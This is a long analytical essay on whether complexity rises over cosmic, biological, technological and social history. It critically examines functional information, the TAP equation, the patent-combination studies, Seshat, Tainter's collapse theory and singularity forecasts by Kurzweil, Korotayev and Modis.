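For a mineral or an atomic nucleus, "function" can mean just being stable. Wong and colleagues call this selection for static persistence. A second kind of selection favors things that last by keeping a process going while matter passes through them, such as a star, a hurricane or an animal. Wong and colleagues add a third, for the ability to generate novelty, which they think explains why life keeps evolving new functions. They also give a nonliving example: old stars produced only about 20 minerals, while Earth has more than 5,900.

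The proposal does not conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy tends to rise. Order can increase in one place as long as disorder increases enough elsewhere. Hazen and Wong discuss how the two laws relate in *Time's Second Arrow*, a book for general readers published in February 2026. The first arrow is rising entropy, and the second is rising functional information. According to Carnegie Science, Wong compared the second arrow at a press briefing to the history of cocktails, in which bartenders have tried countless mixtures and the recipes people like have survived.

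Selection has increased functional information in laboratory experiments and simulations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* describes how Szostak made many RNA strands, picked out those that stuck to a target, mutated them slightly and repeated the process. With each round, the functional information of the best strands moved closer to the theoretical maximum. In 2007, Hazen and Szostak found a similar rise, sometimes in sudden jumps, in simulated organisms that evolved to do calculations.

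### Objections to the law

The amount of functional information depends on which function someone chooses. An enzyme may score highly for one reaction and close to zero for almost every other. Wong and colleagues reply that this does not make the measure subjective, because a scientist can specify the function and the surroundings objectively. That answer is sound if the function is fixed in advance, but almost anything can score highly if people may choose the function afterwards. For example, someone could shuffle a pack of cards and define its function as being in exactly the resulting order. Only one of the 52! possible orders meets that definition, so the pack has about 226 bits of functional information, although nothing selected it. A claim that functional information has risen since the Big Bang therefore needs a rule for choosing functions across atoms, minerals and animals, and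 the 2023 paper does not supply one.

The fraction is also very hard to calculate. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) calculated it for a simple model of a cell that needs a strand of genetic material to work, but only for a shortlist of 160 strands, because the full set of possible strands was far too large to check. About 63 of the 160 were good enough, which gives 1.34 bits. A different shortlist could have given a different figure.

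Hazen accepts that nobody can calculate the functional information of even one living cell. He compares the problem to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions nobody can calculate either, though engineers can still steer spacecraft through it. The comparison is not very convincing, because engineers can estimate the error in an asteroid's predicted position and then check it with a telescope. We have no such estimate for a cell's functional information, and no later observation to check it against. The astrobiologist Sara Walker, who helped develop a rival measure called assembly theory, told Quanta Magazine that she did not see how anyone could objectively test the law.

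Wong and colleagues suggest one test of their idea on Saturn's moon Titan, which has a rich carbon chemistry and no known life. They propose that graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, may form there and store hydrogen, which could help replace the methane that drives the chemistry. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for it. Finding graphene would make the idea more interesting, but ordinary chemistry might explain its presence. If there is no graphene, supporters could say that selection on Titan is too weak.

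Another objection is that the law adds little to the idea of selection. Strands that meet a strict standard are always a subset of those that meet a looser one. So if selection improves performance at a fixed task, and the set of possible arrangements stays the same, functional information cannot fall. This follows from the definition, without any new law. Evidence that stars, minerals and life all keep improving in the same sense would be new. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) reports a simulation in which differences in persistence alone concentrated the population in long-lived patterns, with no heredity and no programmed goal. The result demonstrates selection, but the paper says explicitly that it does not demonstrate open-ended growth.

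Lynch (2025), in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, is much harsher. He accuses the law's supporters of ignoring a century of evolutionary biology, including the roles of mutation and chance, and of offering neither usable definitions nor supporting data. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, quotes the paper at length in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) and adds the example of tapeworms, which have lost their gut and much of their sensory equipment. But Coyne thinks Lynch goes too far in saying that only a few lineages have become more complex.

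The 2023 paper answers the tapeworm objection by pointing out that a parasite can lose some functions while getting better at the one under selection, which raises its functional information for that function. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) respond to another critic that simple things can persist, that atoms and minerals may reach a limit, and that bacteria look less simple when seen as members of large communities. They deny that nature has a goal or that more functional information is morally better.

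These replies protect the law, but if a tapeworm's simplification can count as an increase, the law no longer predicts that organisms will become more complex. *Why Does Life Exist?* (2026) shows mathematically that greater function need not mean greater complexity. In its model, a system survives if it has not ruled out whatever the future turns out to require. When every combination of future requirements is equally likely, each extra possibility that the system leaves open doubles its chance of survival. Functional information rises among the survivors, but the formula does not include the number of parts. Selection for function therefore pushes toward better performance, which sometimes requires more parts and sometimes fewer.

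### What could push technology

Selection for function fits technology better than it fits minerals. Wong and colleagues extend their law to computer code, languages and scientific knowledge. Engineers combine many components and try many arrangements, and buyers and users keep some of the results. The function is often explicit, such as the light a lamp gives per watt. Inventors can also reject a bad design on paper without waiting for it to fail, which Hazen thinks takes technology "way beyond Darwinism".

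Better performance doesn't always mean more parts. A jet engine has far fewer moving parts than the piston engine it replaced in fighter aircraft. A smartphone has fewer moving parts than a typewriter, but it has billions of transistors. Whether complexity rose in that case depends on the scale at which parts are counted, as McShea warns about animals.

Part of the rise in technology's complexity may also be passive, as in the earlier example of lamps that inventors changed at random. Far more people now invent things, which would raise the maximum complexity even if nothing pushed complexity upward. The minimum complexity has barely changed, since hammers are still sold, and this leaves the question open. Comparing products with their ancestors would be more informative, and manufacturers' parts lists make that easier for engines than for fossils. A researcher would need to include products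 that became simpler and decide beforehand what counts as a part.

The zero-force law has a counterpart in handmade goods. Gunsmiths made muskets whose parts differed slightly from gun to gun, until armies demanded interchangeable parts. Lynch's argument may apply to old software, where programmers keep adding exceptions that nobody has a strong enough reason to remove. The major transitions are a looser analogy. Power stations that once ran separately now depend on a shared grid, but they do not reproduce, so the biological explanation does not apply directly.

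In technology, the clearest push toward complexity comes from what people select, and they can change what they select. When the European Union phased out most filament bulbs, it made efficiency matter more and a low purchase price matter less, though engineers were still under pressure to make better lamps.

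## How does technology build on itself, and can it go backwards?

Buyers and users can only choose among technologies that somebody has already made, so their choices don't explain where a new kind of machine comes from. No series of small improvements will turn a piston engine into a jet engine. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that engineers arrive at new technologies mainly by combining old ones. His example is the Global Positioning System, which combines satellites, atomic clocks, computer chips, and radio transmitters and receivers. Radar also relies on a natural effect, the reflection of radio waves by metal objects, but engineers could use that effect only because they already had transmitters and receivers.

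Arthur calls this process combinatorial evolution. Each new technology can become a component of later ones. *An -ology of technology*, a review of his 2009 book in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that each component is itself a small technology. Arthur compares technology to a coral reef, which grows out of itself but only through the work of small organisms, a role people play in technology.

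Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested the idea on logic circuits, which turn one pattern of ones and zeros into another. Their program started with a single component, a gate that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it randomly wired together 2 to 12 existing circuits and checked the result against a list of needs, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit met a need better than the current best one, or with fewer components, it replaced that circuit and became available as a component itself.

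Most of the random circuits were useless, but within 250,000 steps the program had built a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers, and a streamlined version managed 8-bit numbers. A circuit with as many inputs and outputs as the 8-bit adder could perform any of more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different functions, so the program had practically no chance of finding the right one directly. It reached it through simpler circuits that were already useful. When Arthur and Polak took one of these, a circuit that adds three single bits, off the list of needs, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

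The experiment therefore supports the idea that combining existing technologies produces complexity, but only where easier needs lead up to harder ones. Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves, and most of the complicated circuits on it repeat a simple pattern. When they asked for randomly chosen functions instead, the program often couldn't produce them.

### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for things that are one step away from what already exists. Nobody could build a space shuttle, for instance, until there were rockets. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) note in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* that, as in a tech tree, existing things enable new ones without making them certain. Hourglasses, for example, need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East were making about 2,000 years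 ago. But the earliest evidence of an hourglass, according to Asterisk, is an Italian painting from 1338.

Kauffman and several colleagues have turned the adjacent possible into an equation, known as the TAP equation (for "theory of the adjacent possible"). Suppose a society has M kinds of things. In each step, someone may modify one of them, combine two, combine three, and so on. Let a be the chance that a given single item leads to something new, a² the chance for a given pair, a³ for a given trio. With two items, the expected number of new things is a + a + a², which equals (1 + a)² − 1. The same pattern holds for any number of items:

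new items per step = (1 + a)ᴹ − 1

If a = 0.01, growth is very slow at first and then very fast. The last column of the table shows a version in which society also loses 1 percent of its items at each step.

| Items in existence (M) | New items per step | Items lost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 500 | 144 | 5 |

Steel and colleagues show that without losses, a society starting with 10 items would on average have infinitely many after about 242 steps. It would spend about 195 of those steps getting from 10 items to 100. With losses, a society with only 10 items is at real risk of losing them all, because its gains barely exceed its losses. In ten simulated runs with these values, three societies lost everything, and in the other seven the number of items exploded. The explosion came quickly once a society had about 100 items.

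No economy can hold infinitely many things, so the equation must fail at some point. It treats every pair of items as equally promising, even an unlikely pair such as a harpoon and a teapot. It leaves out people's needs, the cost of trying things out and the limit on the number of people available to try them. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, suggest that a shortage of inventors might slow the explosion, but they leave this for later work. The equation also counts the same combination as new at every step, although correcting for this slows growth only slightly in the case they examine. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes versions in which items age, which in some cases prevents the explosion.

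*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) nevertheless uses the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. The paper argues that people have tinkered in much the same way for at least 200,000 years and that a sudden take-off was certain to come eventually, but that its arrival in England around 1800 was largely an accident. Rulers who seize inventions or kill inventors make success less likely, which delays the take-off but cannot prevent it.

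This is inevitability in the weak sense, and the evidence even for that is thin. Koppl and colleagues chose the model's constants so that its output would match estimates of world production since AD 1. They set one of these constants, the number of kinds of goods in AD 1, at 50 or 88, yet Steel and colleagues suggest that Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier. The take-off is also certain only because the model counts net gains, so its stock of goods can never shrink.

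A long flat stretch followed by a steep rise is a common shape, and other processes could produce it. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that the TAP equation roughly fits the growth of molecules over 13.8 billion years, of species over 4 billion and of human tools. Because the equation can be made to fit all three, we learn little from it about what drives any of them. It is also of little use for predicting dates, since Cortês and colleagues find no warning of the explosion in the flat part of the curve.

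### Two centuries of patents

American patents offer a more direct test of whether inventors work by combining technologies. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies responsible for its novelty, and they relabel old patents when they add a code. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77 percent had at least two. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12 percent.

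Until about 1870, the number of codes grew as fast as the number of patents. After that, new codes became much rarer, but inventors kept finding new combinations of existing ones. About 60 percent of patents introduced a new combination, and the other 40 percent reused an earlier one. This ratio stayed roughly the same for almost two hundred years.

These findings strongly support Arthur's account, at least for patented inventions. They fit the TAP equation less well. Patents have not become more likely to contain something new, though one might expect that if a larger stock of components were enough to speed up invention. Youn and colleagues also calculate that the possible combinations vastly outnumber those that inventors have used. The pace of invention has therefore probably depended less on the supply of combinations than on how many people were inventing and what they found worth trying.

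Inventors reuse some combinations of technologies far more often than they would if they searched at random. About half of recent patents with several technology codes have all their codes in one broad class. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) treats the first patent to pair two codes as a step into the adjacent possible, and reports traces of such pairings in language before they occur.

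Patent codes are an imperfect measure of an invention's components because they record only what examiners considered new about it. Part of the rise in codes per patent could also come from finer labelling.

### A model in which most societies run out of resources

The TAP equation leaves out what people want technologies for. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, put this back, along with the cost of maintaining technologies that don't work. Their model represents all of a society's technologies as one string of bits, T, and all its needs, problems and goals as another, S. Both start with two random bits, and a longer string stands for greater complexity. Each generation then goes through four steps:

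1. The model measures the fit between the strings. It counts the fewest bits one would have to insert, delete or change to turn T into S, divides by the length of the longer string, and subtracts the result from 1. The fit, E, is 1 if the strings are identical.
2. The society receives resources equal to (length of S × E) − (length of T × (1 − E)). The first part is the benefit of meeting needs, and the second is the cost of ineffective technology.
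3. These resources determine how many changes the society can try. A coin toss decides whether each change is to T or S, and the change itself deletes, flips or adds a bit at random.
4. The society adopts or rejects each change, either by chance or by selection.

For example, if T is 1011 and S is 10111, adding one bit to T would make them the same. The fit is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, and the society receives 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 3.2 units of resources.

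Two settings, one for technologies and one for needs, control how strong selection is. If the setting for technologies is 0.9, the society adopts a tenth of all proposed changes whatever their effect, and adopts the rest only if they improve the fit. The setting for needs works the same way, so a society can also come to want what its technology already does well. A run stops after 10,000 generations, when the technology string reaches 10,000 bits, or when the society has used up its resources, including its initial reserve of 100 units.

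About 98 percent of runs ended with resources exhausted. Every society failed when outcomes depended almost entirely on chance. Societies lasted longest on average when selection was nearly the only influence, but most stayed very simple, with strings of about 11 bits. Their technologies and needs matched so closely that few changes could improve the fit. A small minority of societies kept growing with no sign of a limit, mostly where selection was strong but chance still occasionally disturbed the match.

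The 98 percent figure pools 1,000 runs at each combination of settings, including many in which societies adopt harmful changes almost as readily as helpful ones, so it is not an estimate of how often real societies fail. Pooling doesn't fully explain the high figure, though, because even at the most favourable combination only about 11 percent of runs reached 10,000 generations.

Much of the rest comes from starting small, because a single mistake hurts a simple society far more than a complex one. If one bit of a two-bit technology is wrong, the fit is 0.5 and the benefit equals the cost, leaving the society with nothing. If one bit in 200 is wrong, the society still receives 198 of a possible 200 units.

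Exhaustion is also permanent in the model. A failing society has no neighbours to trade with or copy from, and nobody can resettle the area later. Winters and Charbonneau acknowledge that they left out contact between societies and made three other simplifications: the initial reserve, the even split of effort between technologies and needs, and the rule that each added need raises possible income by the same amount. The inventors in the model also lack the foresight of real engineers.

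The model and the TAP equation lead to nearly opposite conclusions because they differ in the resources needed to keep technologies. Growth eventually explodes if keeping ideas takes no resources, but a society that has to maintain its technologies out of what they produce can fail before growth takes off. Neither model can be used to establish which situation is closer to history.

### One scale for 414 societies

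Historians have tried to measure how societies became more complex. Seshat is a databank that records historical and archaeological information in a standard form. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) uses it to compare 414 societies from 30 areas around the world, at intervals of a century. The record for each area begins with the start of farming and in some places runs to 1900. David Christian, who devised the eight thresholds, co-wrote the paper.

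The team coded 51 variables and grouped them into nine characteristics. Three of these measure size: population, territory and the population of the largest town. The others are levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, specialised texts, and money. The team then used principal component analysis to find the single score that accounts for as much of the variation between societies as possible. That score accounted for 77 percent of the variation, compared with the ninth, or about 11 percent, expected if the nine characteristics had been unrelated.

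The team also left out one region at a time and tried to predict its societies' characteristics from patterns elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the typical result was 0.91 for North America but 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Predictions tended to be worst for regions with few societies to predict. The complexity score generally rose over time, with occasional falls.

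Size accounts for only part of this result. Three of the nine characteristics measure size, so some overlap was certain, but all nine contributed about equally to the score. Size might still have caused the other characteristics to develop, since a large empire needs clerks and tax records more than a village does. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* examines the order of events in the Seshat data and finds that societies first grew larger, then improved their record-keeping and economic systems, and then grew larger again. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, regrouped 271 Seshat societies and found two clearly separate types, which a single smooth scale tends to hide.

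Critics led by Tosh argued that the study should have included population density, that a second dimension might matter more than it appeared, and that the treatment of missing data was unsound. The Seshat team had filled each gap with values estimated from the rest of the data. In *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues answer that a small, simple society can be densely populated if food is plentiful. They add that their results held up when they varied how much data was missing, and that guessing values by hand would be worse.

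Coding is a more serious worry. Research assistants enter most of the values and then consult specialists, as Seshat's *How we work* explains. Historians attacked this procedure in criticising a later Seshat paper on religion, and Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended it in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*. The religion paper had missing data, and its authors retracted it in 2021 after a dispute about this. The 2018 study used different variables and filled its gaps differently, so the retraction doesn't refute it, but both studies collected data in the same way. Later research is not a very independent check, because six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity listed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* use Seshat.

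The broad finding is probably right, because large states with writing, officials and coinage are hard to miss even in poor data. It shows that these features tend to rise and fall together, but not that any particular society had to acquire them or would keep them.

### The disputed case of Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded, with perhaps two dozen kinds of items. They had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or fish hooks, though mainland Australians used all three. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, and around the same time people stopped eating fish with scales. The archaeologist Rhys Jones, who drew attention to these changes in the 1970s, thought that isolation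 had slowly impoverished Tasmanian culture.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a way this could happen. Suppose that everyone learns a craft by imitating its most skilled practitioner. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but results vary, and in a large group somebody will probably do better and become the next teacher. Let α be how far a typical learner falls short, β how much results vary, and N the number of learners. Then, on average:

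change in skill per generation = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill improves only if the group is large enough, and the size required rises very steeply with the difficulty of the craft. If α is five times β, about 83 learners are enough to maintain the craft. If α is nine times β, about 4,550 learners are needed. An isolated population of 4,000 could keep the easy craft forever and gradually lose the hard one, without anyone becoming less intelligent or deciding to give it up.

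Critics question both the facts and the explanation. Tasmanians may never have used some of the tools they are said to have lost. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend mainly on their environment, and that simple tools were adequate for the food available in Tasmania. Giving up fish might have made sense if seals and shellfish provided more food for the same effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues concluded that the archaeological evidence generally doesn't support a link between population size and cultural complexity.

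The disappearance of bone tools is good evidence that a society can go thousands of years without a technology it once had, but much weaker evidence that a small population was the reason. Henrich's mechanism may well be real, but evidence from one island isn't enough to separate its effect from that of a change in climate, diet or preference.

### When complexity costs more than it brings

Large societies can lose complexity too. In his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They appoint officials, train specialists, build canals and maintain armies, all of which take food and money to support. The early solutions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less for their cost. Farmers irrigate the best land first, for instance, and each later canal costs more and waters poorer fields.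 Eventually further complexity brings little benefit, and the society has few reserves left when a drought or invasion comes. Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of complexity, and thought it could be a reasonable response to these costs.

Rome was one of Tainter's main examples. Early conquests paid for themselves, and after seizing the treasury of Macedonia in 167 BC the Romans stopped taxing their own citizens in Italy. Once Rome ran out of rich neighbours to conquer, it had to pay for its army and administration out of each year's harvest. Emperors put less and less silver in the coins and then raised taxes to support a larger army and more officials. For many peasants in the western provinces, he argued, the end of the empire meant fewer burdens.

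Tainter saw the same pattern in invention. He and two of the researchers behind the patent-code study, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, reported in 2010 that American patents per inventor had fallen by about a fifth since the 1970s. This may mean that discoveries are getting harder to make, but inventors had also begun to work in larger teams, which lowers patents per person even if each team produces as many patents as before.

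The argument explains why adding complexity isn't always an advantage, a point that accounts that treat growing complexity as progress tend to miss. But nobody can measure the returns on complexity for a whole ancient society, and if historians infer falling returns from the collapse itself, no collapse could disprove the theory. Returns can also recover after falling, as they did when coal gave industrial societies far more energy than wood had. Many archaeologists doubt that "collapse" is the right word for cases such as the Maya, whose southern cities emptied while the people, their languages and much of their farming survived.

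### One society's losses and the world's knowledge

When a state collapses, a technology can disappear from one region but survive in others. Around 1200 BC, states fell across much of the eastern Mediterranean. In Greece, the palaces burned and people stopped using Linear B, the script in which palace clerks had kept accounts. Greeks then went without writing for about four centuries. But Egyptians and Phoenicians went on writing, and Greeks eventually adapted the Phoenician alphabet, which was much easier to learn than Linear B.

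The historian Ian Morris thinks this is typical. In the interview *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, he says later collapses have been larger and more abrupt than earlier ones, yet each low point has been higher than the last. Recovery has also become faster, he says, because no collapse has ever covered the whole planet. Places that escape can pass on what they know. A society with neighbours is therefore much safer than the solitary societies in Winters and Charbonneau's model, or than Tasmania was.

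The history of weapons also suggests that contact between regions matters more than the condition of any one state. *Rise of the war machines* uses Seshat data to follow military technologies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. According to *An Introduction to Seshat*, the best predictors of change were world population, connections between regions, and enabling advances such as ironworking and horse riding. A state's size and the sophistication of its government made little difference.

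The world's stock of knowledge can still shrink. In Arthur and Polak's circuit experiment, the number of technologies in use sometimes fell, because one good invention could make several others obsolete. The number ever invented could not fall, but only because the program kept every design. People forget, especially skills that nobody wrote down. In the 2000s, American engineers had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some nuclear warheads, after production had stopped and most of the experienced staff had left. Their first batches failed because the old process had relied on an impurity whose importance the original makers had never recognised.

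The knowledge of how to make Fogbank was lost in one of the richest countries in the world, during peacetime, because nobody needed it for a while. Disuse may therefore erase more knowledge than collapse does, although most of what it erases is probably of little value. Collapse is the greater danger to knowledge that people still need, and the protection against it has always been that other regions escaped. Regions now depend on one another for food, fuel and computer chips, so a failure could spread much further than it did in 1200 BC. No past collapse has reached every region, so past recoveries are poor evidence of what would happen after one that did.

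## Can the long trend forecast what AI will become?

Several writers place artificial intelligence at the end of a long trend that runs from the first stars to the power grid. In *Threshold 9 Big History as a Roadmap for the Future*, Bohan sketches a ninth threshold for the next hundred years, with AI as one theme alongside climate change and population growth. Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere* begins its account 3.5 billion years ago and presents AI as the latest stage of the "noosphere", the web of human thought that grew out of the living world. Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025) call AI "yet another bifurcation" in *The Universe Learning Itself*, meaning a point where a system switches to a new kind of behaviour. They say they do not claim predictive power across all the scales they cover.

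The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that the long trend can forecast what AI will become. His law of accelerating returns holds that progress speeds up because each advance supplies better tools for making the next. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he supported this with figures for the computing power a dollar buys, and with charts in which the time between major events shrinks from billions of years to decades. He expected a "singularity" in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

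According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), the word "singularity" combines three ideas, which are acceleration, a break in human history, and superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level). Charts of past events can support only the claim of acceleration. Kurzweil's computing figures are decent evidence for it, because anyone can check what a processor costs and how fast it runs. The charts of major events are weaker evidence, because someone has to choose which events to include.

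### A formula with a date in it

Kurzweil took one of his charts from a list of 27 milestones by Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster. It runs from the first stars of the Milky Way to the internet. Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, finds that a different curve fits much better:

milestones per year = C / (T − t)

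Here t is the year, and C and T are constants chosen to fit the list. Korotayev gets C = 2.054 and T = 2029. With C rounded to 2, the rate is one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. It reaches two per year in 2028 and 730 per year on the day before T. At T the formula divides by zero. An exponential curve, such as one that doubles every ten years, stays finite in every year.

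The date comes from taking the reciprocal of the formula. This gives the time to the next milestone as (T − t)/C, a straight line that falls to zero at T. Any list of events with steadily shrinking gaps will produce such a date, whether or not anything happens then.

Korotayev did the same with 20 turning points compiled by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had used none of Modis's sources. He got a C of 1.886 and a T of 2027, whereas Panov had calculated 2004. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a curve of the same form to world population, and it became infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Population had stopped following the curve by the early 1970s. Korotayev therefore expects no explosion of technology around 2029 either, and interprets T as a sign that acceleration is giving way to a long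 slowdown.

Taken literally, the formula is already failing. It implies that the number of milestones between two dates is C times the natural logarithm of (T − first date)/(T − second date). From the start of 2009 to the start of 2027, the time remaining before T falls from 20 years to 2, so the formula gives 2.054 × ln 10, or about 4.7 milestones. AI is an obvious candidate for one, but it is hard to name nearly four more on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

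The predicted date of the singularity depends on the method used to calculate it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* refits both lists by another method and gets 2058, give or take 18 years, for Modis's list and 2016 for Panov's. If the rate rises in steps from one milestone to the next, as it must when milestones are separate events, it never becomes infinite. The stepwise model puts the next milestone at about 2045 and another at about 2065, after the supposed singularity.

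### Why the curve fits so well

Korotayev's curves account for 99.9 percent of the variation in both lists. He had doubted many of the entries, and began to take them seriously only when he saw that two people had independently produced nearly the same curve.

A less exciting explanation for the fit is that Korotayev's formula describes any list in which each event is half as long ago as the one before, such as 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion and 500 million years ago. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the rate is 2 divided by the age, which is the formula with C = 2 and T = today. Modis's second through sixth dates roughly follow this pattern, at 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion, 430 million and 210 million years ago. The gaps on his list also range from six billion years to 45 years, so even a badly misdated event hardly lowers the score.

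So the close fit mostly shows that the dates roughly halve, and the people who make the lists might have caused that. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found the same halving in the subjects of the main chapters of history books, going back 40,000 years. In *2006* (2007), he suggests that individuals and societies may give equal memory to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they go. Someone who gives one chapter to the last fifty years and another to the two centuries before that will find acceleration in any past. Modis and Panov used different sources, but they could easily have shared this habit.

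It would also explain why T is always close to the time of writing. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notices that printing arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in 1540. Population curves give similar results. Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon 30 years ahead.

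None of this proves that the acceleration is an illusion. People used much the same stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, while computers have changed greatly within decades. But real acceleration and our habit of paying more attention to recent events both bend the curve the same way, and we can't separate their effects using a list of dates.

### The same dates on a bell curve

Modis has since reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* covers only human history, with 14 milestones from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI, which Modis dates to 2023. He collected 128 events from sources including ChatGPT, an earlier list of his own, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He then grouped events that were close in time and averaged the dates in each group.

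Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The idea is that a big change matters more, and so does one that lasts. He then assumes that all 14 milestones are equally important, which leaves

added complexity = constant / years until the next milestone

The most recent milestones look like this if the constant is 1:

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Added complexity |
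|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | unknown | unknown |

The bell curve that Modis fitted to the 13 known values peaks between the internet and AI. On this curve AI should add 0.035, or 1 divided by 28.6 years, so the next milestone of equal importance is due in about 2052. Using only the events that appear at least twice in the collection gives a date of 2050. Modis thinks this milestone might combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. Later milestones would be increasingly far apart, with the next two in about 2092 and 2163.

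The curve fits the 13 values closely, but all of them are on its rising side, and the internet's value is the highest so far. The fall after the peak therefore comes from the choice of a bell curve. Modis defends that choice by analogy with systems such as cream mixing into coffee, in which complexity is supposed to rise and then fall. Even if the analogy is sound, it gives no reason to put the peak in our lifetimes. He also acknowledges that the values before the Renaissance follow an exponential, so the top of the curve depends on a few recent dates.

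Modis's curve and Korotayev's formula both describe the past well, but their forecasts differ. Modis's "added complexity" and Korotayev's "milestones per year" are the same quantity, 1 divided by the number of years between milestones. For 2023, Korotayev's formula gives 0.34, which puts the next milestone about three years away. Modis's curve gives a tenth of that, which puts it 29 years away.

The choice between them can depend on whether a single event counts as a new milestone. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 3*, the futurist John Smart writes that humanity crossed a long-awaited threshold in February 2026, when OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to debug its own training. If this is a new milestone, AI's gap was three years and its added complexity is 0.33, about nine times the internet's and almost exactly on Korotayev's curve. If it is part of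 the AI milestone of 2023, the bell curve still holds. Modis groups events by date, so the answer depends on how wide a range of dates he puts in one group.

The same weakness affects milestones that are long past. In 2022 Modis expected AI to arrive by 2033, which would have put the gap between the internet and AI at 38 years and the internet's added complexity at 0.026. Dating AI to 2023 instead raised the internet's contribution by more than a third, although nothing about the internet of 1995 had changed. AI's own contribution will remain unknown until another milestone of equal importance occurs, so the method can't be used to judge AI now.

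Catastrophes count as evidence of rising complexity, just as inventions do, because either one shortens the gap before it. One of the 14 milestones combines the number zero, the compass and the fall of Rome. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis's older list goes back to the Big Bang and includes the asteroid collision that killed off the dinosaurs.

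When someone told Modis that Facebook belonged on his list, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of Facebook, or even of the internet. He answers that the list includes only events of the very highest importance, and that his forecast depends mainly on those since the Renaissance, which is recent enough that nobody has forgotten anything comparable. This deals fairly well with the worry that important events have been forgotten, but not with the risk that recent ones are overrated. The internet and AI may seem equal in importance to the printing press partly because we live with them, and the calculation works only if they really are equal.

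### Forecasts of slowing and decline

LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, also expects the pace of change to slow, but he argues from particular fields instead of a list of milestones. World population growth peaked at about 2.2 percent a year in the 1960s. Discoveries in fundamental physics came fastest in the early to mid-twentieth century, when physicists developed relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics, and have since become harder and more expensive. He thinks technology as a whole may follow the same S-shaped course.

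Slower change need not mean less complexity. LePoire expects much of the complexity to move into components that users don't have to understand. An electric car, for example, has fewer parts than a petrol car, but the research behind its battery and driving software is more demanding. He also says that the future is "not determined" and considers collapse possible. Rapid growth often levels off in his examples, but they can't be used to predict when AI's growth will, because the early part of an S-curve looks the same whether its ceiling is near or far, and AI could be at the start of a new curve.

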